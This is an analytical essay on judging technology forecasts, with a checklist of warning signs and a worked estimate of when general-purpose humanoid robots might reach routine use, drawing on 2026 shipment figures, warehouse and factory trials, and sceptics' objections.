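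A speaker's financial interest in a technology is a poor guide to timing, because companies have a motive to exaggerate whether or not their product is ready. Forecasters still have a plausible reason to check a speaker's employer, investments and funding. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes hype as exaggerated talk designed to create confidence and persuade people that a technology is desirable and inevitable, which helps a venture look legitimate.

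Four of the speakers in the table who had a stake in their claims were right. The clearest example of people with nothing to sell being wrong is the speech researchers surveyed in 1997, who were too optimistic about dictation. Modesty did not guarantee accuracy either, since Dostert's announcement included honest cautions and his dates were still wrong.

Public excitement is a poor substitute for these signals. The consulting firm Gartner popularised the "hype cycle", in which expectations soar, collapse and then recover as a technology matures. The Economist estimated in 2024 that only about a fifth of breakthrough technologies follow that path, and that six in ten of those that fall into disillusionment never recover. Forecasters therefore cannot assume that useful products will follow a collapse in enthusiasm.

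### How easily a useless signal fits

Anyone who tries enough signals on a few known outcomes will find one that fits them. A worthless signal with a 50% chance of matching each outcome will match at least 12 of 15 cases about 1.8% of the time (576 ÷ 2¹⁵). With eight independent signals like this, the chance that at least one matches 12 or more is 1 − 0.9824⁸, or about 13%.

Ten cases give even less protection against chance matches. A signal no better than a coin flip would match at least eight of ten cases 5.5% of the time, and the chance that at least one of eight such signals would do so is 36%. For nine or more matches, that chance falls to 8%, so the best scores in the table look better than luck. But this assumes that the forecaster picked the eight signals in advance. Someone who tried 50 and reported the best would have a 42% chance of finding at least one that matched nine or more.

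Combining signals makes the problem worse. A rule requiring both that errors have minor consequences and that the necessary devices already exist matches all ten outcomes. But it is one of 56 possible rules, because eight signals make 28 pairs and a forecaster can join each pair with "and" or "or".

Splitting the cases by date partly tests these signs. The table below also lists any supporting evidence from outside the ten cases, which matters more than one or two matches among them.

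| Signal | Matches, 1954–1997 and 2007 (of 5) | Matches, 2012–2020 (of 5) | Mechanism or outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind test | 4 | 2 | Good for checking results, none for timing |
| Test like the job | 5 | 5 | Medical programs that did worse in new hospitals |
| Cheap errors | 4 | 5 | The test-miles calculation |
| Existing devices | 4 | 5 | Diffusion research and the spread of chatbots |
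| Already in use | 2 | 4 | Close to the definition of deployment |
| Narrow task | 5 | 4 | The study of readiness levels |
| Falling human backup | No data | No data | Lower wage costs and fewer failures |
| Nothing to sell | 4 | 2 | Hype research, which explains the motive but not the timing |

In 2011, a forecaster with only the five earlier cases would have rated blind tests and low-stakes errors as equally good signs. Over the next five cases, blind tests matched two outcomes and low-stakes errors matched all five. The earlier cases included only one success, AT&T's, so they could not show well which sign was better.

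Hinton's forecast about radiologists, which is not among the ten, is another test of these signs. Two of them correctly suggest that the forecast was premature, because a missed tumour is harmful and hard to notice, and because the forecast covered all of radiology instead of a narrow task. The sign based on existing devices wrongly suggests a real turning point, because hospitals already had the scanners and computers.

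The four best signals are also less independent than they appear in the table. Test conditions, errors with minor consequences and existing devices were all present in the same four successes, and narrowness in three of them. All four successes were software that people could reach through a telephone or computer, so the signals may all reflect that one difference. Multiplying their effects would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

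A rough estimate of the signs' predictive value is still possible. Errors did little harm in all four successes but in only one of the six premature promises, so this sign was six times as common among the successes. A standard correction for small samples, which adds one imaginary case with the sign and one without it to each group, lowers the ratio to (5 ÷ 6) ÷ (2 ÷ 8), or 3.3. With that ratio, a forecaster who started from the ten promises' 40% success rate would move to 69% on seeing the sign. Because the signs were chosen after the outcomes were known, a ratio of about 2 for all the signs combined seems more prudent. That would raise 40% to 57% if the signs are favourable and lower it to 25% if they are not.

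### A checklist

The questions that can settle a forecast fastest come first.

1. Are people outside the developing team already using this system repeatedly for the whole promised task? If so, routine use has arrived and only its spread is left to forecast.
2. What does a mistake cost, and how would the user notice it? If it could kill someone, divide 3 by the highest acceptable failure rate and compare the answer with the number of failure-free trials so far.
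3. What will the system meet on the job that was missing from the test?
4. What would a customer have to buy, rebuild or learn, and does anyone already pay for this task?
5. How often do people step in, and how much has that rate fallen in a year under the same conditions?
6. Who set and scored the test? If the developers did, doubt the result. If outsiders did, trust the result but leave the date alone.
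7. If the first question has not settled the matter, start at about 40%. Move to about 57% if the answers to questions 2 to 4 are mostly favourable, or to about 25% if they are mostly not.

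## Judging a claim that is still open: general-purpose robots in 2026

On 5 January 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company NVIDIA, declared in a press release, "The ChatGPT moment for robotics is here" (NVIDIA, 2026). The release described robots that could quickly learn many tasks, unlike factory arms that repeat one. Nobody knows yet whether he is right, so the claim is a fair test of the checklist.

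Huang has given different dates for robots' "ChatGPT moment". OODA Loop's *Don't hold your breath for robots' ChatGPT moment* quotes him as saying in January 2025 that it was "just around the corner" and in January 2026 that it was "nearly here". Bu's *The Lesson Jensen Huang Learned After Nvidia Nearly Went Bankrupt* reports that by the summer of 2026 he was telling an interviewer it had happened a few years earlier, when Nvidia first generated a video of a hand picking up a glass. Under the rules used for Gates and Musk, these statements count as one declaration, made in January 2025.

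### What Huang and the robot makers promised

ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch. Huang's January 2026 claim had failed by March if he meant that robots would spread as fast, but it can hardly fail if he meant only that a promising method exists. Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026) quotes a version in which the moment comes "when machines begin to understand, reason and act in the real world". That version lists robotaxis among the first to benefit, although they had already been carrying passengers for years.

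A useful test lies between these two readings. The claim comes true if people outside the developing team can give a robot a new manual task without hiring a programmer, in a place that hasn't been rebuilt for it. Such robots must also reach large-scale use. Huang named no deadline, so the ten-year rule sets one of January 2035.

Other speakers were more specific. Many of them sell humanoids, which are robots with two arms and a roughly human shape, usually with legs. A general-purpose robot doesn't have to look like a person, but most of the money and publicity has gone to the ones that do.

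| Statement | Deadline | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Huang, January 2025: a ChatGPT moment for general robotics | January 2035 | Open |
| Huang, January 2026: humanoids with human-level ability | End of 2026 | Open for a few more weeks, with no sign of it |
| Musk, July 2024: useful Optimus robots in Tesla's own factories | End of 2025 | Premature |
| Musk, January 2026: Optimus on sale to the public | End of 2027 | Open |
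| Figure, early 2025: a path to 100,000 robots in four years | Early 2029 | Open |
| 1X, October 2025: first household robots delivered to customers | End of 2026 | Unknown |
| Agility, 2026: its Digit 5 robot generally available | End of 2027 | Open |

Musk told investors in January 2026 that Optimus was not yet doing a material amount of work in Tesla's factories, which settles the third row. The claim about human-level ability and the possible date for public sales come from Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. Deliveries of 1X's robot, NEO, would alone be little evidence of what it can do on its own, because the company planned from the start to have employees steer it remotely through chores it could not yet do.

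### What is new

Most of the new robots run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Developers usually start with a network that has already learned from web data how pictures relate to words. People then repeatedly steer a robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the camera images and joint movements. The network learns from these recordings to predict what the person did next.

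When the robot works alone, it carries out a short burst of predicted movements, takes new pictures and predicts again. π0, an early model from the start-up Physical Intelligence, predicts 50 movements at a time, or about one second of motion at its top speed. Nobody has to write a program for the new task, which was also Rethink's aim with Baxter.

Errors build up, though. If the gripper closes a centimetre too far to the left, the next picture may show a situation that never occurred in the recordings, and the next prediction will probably be worse. This affects long tasks most, since a robot that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete ten steps in a row only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

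Google DeepMind's technical report *Gemini Robotics* (2025) contains one of the fuller evaluations. The company gave its model extra training on six long tasks, including folding an origami fox, packing a lunch box and playing a card game, with 2,000 to 5,000 recorded demonstrations of each. The two-armed tabletop robot succeeded in 79% of attempts on average, and in every attempt at packing the lunch box, a task that took over two minutes. In a separate test of eight shorter tasks, the model succeeded more than 70% of the time on seven of them after training on at most 100 demonstrations.

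The second result matters more for deployment. A hundred demonstrations take an hour or less, so a customer's own workers could record them in a morning. But 79% is short of the 90% that Karpathy calls the first nine, and Google DeepMind chose the tasks and scored the attempts itself.

Robots like these can do complex tasks they have seen before, but *Media Monitor* reports that they are highly likely to fail outside their training data. Physical Intelligence has reported signs that a later model, π0.7, can combine familiar skills in new ways. Without training on that particular job, it came close to putting a sweet potato in an air fryer. This is encouraging, but a customer would need the robot to finish the task.

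### Robots shipped

Analysts agree that sales of humanoid robots are growing very fast, but they disagree on how many have been sold. The research firm Omdia put 2025 shipments at about 13,000. Another firm, Counterpoint, expects shipments to rise 210% to more than 50,000 in 2026, according to TMTPost (2026). That forecast implies about 16,000 shipments in 2025 (50,000 ÷ 3.1).

*Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives three counts of humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026: 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global, over 22,000 from Counterpoint, and over 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese makers. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports IDC's count of nearly 25,000, up 432% from a year earlier, which implies only about 4,700 in the first half of 2025.

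Even China's share depends on the source. Koetsier gives 95%, but TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026), which also cites IDC, gives 77.9%. The higher figure may count robots made by Chinese companies, while the lower one may count robots delivered within China.

What buyers do with the robots matters more. Yang (2026), in *Global humanoid robot shipments up nearly 300%*, gives Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of 2026:

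| Use | Share of shipments |
|---|---|
| Shows, research, teaching and data collection | Over 60% |
| Guiding visitors and helping in shops | About 19% |
| Manufacturing | 13% |
| Warehouses and logistics | 5% |

A robot that dances at a shopping centre is in routine, paid use, but it is not doing the work that Huang and Musk have in mind. Robots bought for data collection are used to record demonstrations for training other robots. Their sales show that investors expect robots to become useful, and could stop if that expectation fades.

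Factories and warehouses took roughly 4,000 general-purpose robots in six months, about 18% of the total of 22,000. Factories install about 300,000 ordinary industrial robots in the same time. Some of the 4,000 have wheels instead of legs, such as the S1 from the Chinese company Galbot.

### Work done

Agility Robotics, an Oregon company, has the longest commercial record in the United States. Its robot Digit has legs that bend backward like a bird's and grippers instead of hands. At a warehouse in Georgia run by the logistics company GXO, Digit lifts plastic totes off mobile robots and puts them on conveyors. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) reports a trial there in late 2023, a multi-year contract in June 2024, and more than 100,000 totes moved.

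In November 2025, about 370 working days after the contract, Agility first announced that Digit had moved 100,000 totes, an average of around 270 a day. At a guessed rate of one tote every fifteen seconds, a person could move that many in a little over an hour. The site may not have had more totes for Digit to move, so the figure is a poor measure of the robot's top speed, but it shows how little work the robot was replacing.

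For about eleven months until late 2025, a robot from Figure, a Californian company, loaded sheet-metal parts into a welding fixture at BMW's plant in South Carolina. Figure reported that it loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or roughly three parts every 150 seconds. The company's target for three parts was 84 seconds, so the robot averaged a little over half the intended pace. Waiting for the line probably accounted for some of the gap.

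In early 2026, an executive at the Chinese company UBTech told the Financial Times that its factory humanoid, Walker S2, was 30% to 50% as productive as a person, and only on certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and checking quality. This is unusually good evidence because the company had a strong incentive to give a higher number. Yang also reports that UBTech's competitor Agibot has groups of robots working on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts, and that Galbot's S1 passed an acceptance check on a line at the battery maker CATL in March 2026. The check shows that the robot met CATL's specification at the time, but not how much work it has done since.

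| Robot and site | Task | Speed | Follow-up order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit at GXO | Moving totes | About 270 a day | Multi-year contract after a trial |
| Digit at Toyota in Canada | Unloading totes of car parts | Unknown | Seven robots after a year-long trial |
| Figure 02 at BMW | Loading metal parts | 72 parts an hour | Unknown |
| Walker S2 in Chinese factories | Stacking, inspection | 30% to 50% of a person's | UBTech raised its 2026 target to 5,000 robots |
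| Galbot S1 at CATL | Heavy loads | Unknown | Unknown |

The last column is the most encouraging part of the table. Toyota and GXO agreed to pay for the robot after trying it. UBTech's target is weaker evidence, because the company delivered only about 1,000 humanoids in the first half of the year and would need to deliver about four times as many in the second half to meet it.

No usable count of remote interventions is available for any of these sites. Figure aimed for zero per shift, but that target does not show how many occurred. The omission is serious because remote control has previously made humanoid robots look more capable than they were. According to Understanding AI, Tesla employees steered Optimus robots for part of an event in October 2024 where the robots served drinks and Musk promised that they would "walk among you".

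### Agility's accounts

Agility became a public company in November 2026, which makes its business easier to check than its competitors'. Its earlier robots had run for more than 65,000 hours in total, according to Robotics 24/7's *Agility Robotics goes public, merges with Churchill Capital Corp XI*. About 32 robots would reach that total in a year if each worked a single daily shift, or 2,000 hours a year.

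Agility Robotics had revenue of about $1.8 million in 2025 and an operating loss of close to $140 million, according to Radar Digital's *Agility Robotics debuts on Nasdaq* (2026). It has more than $300 million of orders for its next model, Digit 5, but the customers are committed only if the robot meets agreed milestones and specifications. Black (2026), in *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype*, calculates that the orders cover 1,000 robots for three years at $100,000 a year each. At that price, Agility's 2025 revenue equals one year's charges for 18 robots.

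Whether $100,000 a year is cheap depends on how long and how fast the robot works. If *P* is the yearly price, *h* the hours worked in a year and *s* the robot's speed as a fraction of a person's, the cost of doing what a person does in an hour is

C = P / (h × s)

Black reports that Digit 5 needs nine minutes of charging for every 90 minutes of work, so it could work almost 22 hours a day. The "20-hour battery life" in Deutscher (2026), *Humanoid robot maker Agility Robotics debuts on the Nasdaq after SPAC merger*, is probably the daily working time, including charging breaks. At 20 hours a day, 300 days a year, the robot would run for 6,000 hours. It would then cost about $17 to do the work a person does in an hour if it matched human speed, and $33 at half that speed. If it ran only a single shift of 2,000 hours a year at half speed, the same work would cost $100.

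An American warehouse worker costs an employer very roughly $30 an hour with benefits. A Digit 5 that works around the clock therefore breaks even at about 56% of a person's speed, before counting deployment fees and supervision. A busy warehouse with three shifts could plausibly break even, but a small shop that needs help only in the afternoon would not use the robot for enough hours.

### The case for a turning point

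The best argument for Huang's claim is that the new method is meant to reduce the cost that held earlier robots back. Baxter robots did not learn from one another, but a network trained on many robots and tasks starts a new job with some of the work already done. Its makers can also improve every robot with a software update.

Training data should also become more plentiful as companies sell more robots, and some of it may be produced without robots. Developers can generate artificial training scenes with Cosmos, a set of Nvidia models trained on 20 million hours of robotics and driving videos (Fortune, 2025). If artificial data works nearly as well as real demonstrations, the main technical bottleneck could disappear quickly.

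Robots' bodies have improved as well. Quanta Magazine (2026) credits deep learning with much better perception and control, and describes a revolution since 2016 in actuators, the parts that make robots move. In the finals of a 2015 DARPA contest, several humanoids fell over while trying to open a door or get out of a car. Today's humanoids can run and do backflips.

Gill Pratt, who ran that contest and now heads the Toyota Research Institute (TRI), thinks better AI is moving humanoids forward, though he also warns about missing reasoning, limited data and hype (TRI, *Humanoid Robots Hit a Turning Point as Their Brains Catch Up*). Specialists have been too slow to expect a change of method before, as speech researchers were with neural networks. AI has since advanced faster than most people predicted, and a forecaster who relies only on the history of robot arms may miss a change in the trend.

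### Objections and replies

Brooks made the most detailed case against humanoids in a September 2025 essay on why they would not learn dexterity. He points out that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, which people use constantly to adjust their grip. Videos and most remote-control recordings contain no information about touch. Researchers in speech and vision had spent decades learning how to capture sound and images before neural networks became the standard method, and there is no comparable tradition for touch. He concludes that companies are training on the wrong data and that more of it will not help.

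Figure introduced its next model within weeks, though perhaps not as a deliberate reply. The robot has fingertip sensors that the company says can detect a force of three grams. This addresses only half of the objection, because somebody still has to collect the recordings and find out how to use them. Many jobs also need little sense of touch, such as moving totes, which Digit does with grippers, or packing a lunch box.

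Brooks's second objection is that full-sized walking robots are dangerous when they fall. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions weighs eight times as much and falls twice as far, so it hits the ground, or a person, with about sixteen times the energy. He advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-sized walking robot. This danger may partly explain why small humanoids sell so well for shows.

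Agility accepts much of this. Its co-founder Jonathan Hurst told investors in June 2026 that upcoming versions of Digit would be able to work alongside people, as O'Brien (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet*. Digit 5 has an emergency-stop button, and Agility designed it to put down its load and squat when it meets a safety problem it doesn't understand. Squatting is sensible if the robot has time to do it, but it doesn't help if a leg fails while somebody is standing next to the robot.

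The New York Times quotes Brooks's forecast that over 15 years "a lot of money will have disappeared" in attempts to get performance out of humanoids. He may be right, and Huang's claim about general-purpose robots could still come true. Brooks expects successful robots to have wheels and specialised grippers, whatever their makers call them. If such a robot can learn new jobs in unprepared places, it will fulfil Huang's claim, even though most of the money spent on legs will have been wasted.

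Hans Peter Brondmo led Everyday Robots, a Google project that had robots wiping tables and sorting rubbish in the company's offices until Google closed it in 2023. In a 2024 essay for Wired, he argued that it might take many thousands or even millions of robots working in the real world to collect enough data for anything beyond narrow tasks. Robot makers can reply that about 50,000 robots in 2026 is already in that range, but most of them are performing or standing in laboratories, and dance routines provide little data for tasks such as washing dishes.

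Some of the doubters build humanoids themselves. According to *Media Monitor*, Hurst considers it fundamentally flawed to assume that more training data will solve the problem. When Quanta asked whether Digit could handle any set of stairs or any doorway, he answered, "Not reliably". Marc Theermann, Boston Dynamics' strategy chief, said in an article excerpted by Longreads (2025) that he wasn't sure the company even believed in humanoids in homes in the foreseeable future. These opinions deserve extra weight because both men would gain from saying the opposite.

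Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, went further at Davos in January 2026 and said that none of the humanoid companies had any idea how to make their robots smart enough to be useful. He has founded a company that pursues a different approach, so he has an interest in doubting theirs. The robots' paid work at GXO and Toyota also shows that his claim was too strong, though moving a tote takes little intelligence.

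### The checklist applied

1. **Existing use.** People outside the developing teams use humanoids repeatedly, but only for narrow tasks in places that suit the robots. The GXO contract dates routine use of that kind to June 2024 at the latest. For the whole promised task, the answer is no.

2. **The cost of mistakes.** A dropped tote costs little and everyone can see it. Injuries are different. Suppose a factory accepts one injury caused by a robot per million hours of work beside people. Its supplier then needs three million injury-free hours to be 95% confident of meeting that limit. Digit's 65,000 hours are about 2% of this, and they came from versions that Agility had not yet offered for work alongside people. A thousand Digit 5 robots working 6,000 hours a year would cover three million hours in six months, so factories could have good evidence by 2028 or 2029. Homes, with children,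 pets and stairs, need a separate record.

3. **What the tests left out.** The models fail most often on unfamiliar objects and situations, which is exactly what a general-purpose robot has to handle. The tests at tables also left out walking, falling and other people.

4. **What customers have to buy, and whether they already pay for the task.** Employers pay enormous wage bills for manual work, so demand is no problem. But every customer needs a new machine. Radar Digital puts the purchase price of a Digit 5 at about $200,000, while Black cites a McKinsey estimate that humanoids must cost $20,000 to $50,000 to compete with human labour. Chinese robots are cheaper, but Black also reports that American regulators have put them on an import ban list.

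5. **Human help.** Unknown. No maker has given two comparable intervention rates a year apart.

6. **Who did the testing.** Mostly the developers. Follow-up orders are partial substitutes for an independent test, because Toyota could watch Digit for a year before it signed.

7. **The estimate.** The answers to questions 2 to 4 are mixed for warehouses and poor for homes, which makes them mostly unfavourable for a claim about robots in general. The chance that the promised use arrives by January 2035 therefore falls from 40% to about 25%.

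The last figure is imprecise because it comes from ten old cases. The speed of recent AI progress is a good reason to raise the estimate, but not by much, because millions of machines would have to be built. A range of 20% to 40% seems reasonable.

### When use might come

Growth rates give a rough idea of when humanoid robots could reach large-scale use. The table starts from 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and shows when makers would have shipped ten million in total. That is the fewest that could have tens of millions of regular users, assuming several people share each robot.

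| Yearly growth in shipments | Ten million shipped by |
|---|---|
| 210%, Counterpoint's forecast for 2026 | 2031 |
| 100% | 2033 |
| 50% | 2037 |
| 35%, the growth of the American robot stock in the 1970s | 2040 |

The top row is unlikely because makers would have to triple their output every year, to about 14 million robots in 2031. The table also doesn't subtract robots that wear out, and it includes robots that only dance. History suggests later dates. Adding the 18-year median of Gross and colleagues to 2024 gives 2042, and Brooks would expect hardware to take even longer.

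Robots that can learn new jobs in unprepared workplaces have about an even chance of being in routine use by 2032, and the date is as likely to fall between 2029 and 2037 as outside that range. Routine use in homes will probably come several years later. Large-scale use needs far more machines, and the equivalent range for it is about 2034 to 2050. There is some chance that specialised machines will do the work first and general-purpose robots will never catch up. These estimates are judgements rather than calculations, and several things that outsiders can observe should change them.

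The first evidence will come from Agility's quarterly reports. If the company delivers most of the 1,000 robots by the end of 2028, its revenue should approach $100 million a year. Renewals after the first three years would show that customers found the robots worth the price. If the orders lapse because Digit 5 missed its specifications, the dates should move several years later.

A published intervention rate that halves in a year at the same site would be stronger evidence of progress than any new video. So would a blind test in which outsiders choose the homes or warehouses, the objects and the instructions, and robots finish 90% of the tasks without help. A 99% success rate in such a test would justify bringing the estimated date range for routine use forward to the next two or three years.

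The share of shipments going to factories and warehouses should matter more than the total. If that share rises from 18% to more than half while total sales keep growing, buyers have found real work for the robots. If sales for shows and data collection collapse before then, total shipments could fall sharply even while the robots in factories improve.
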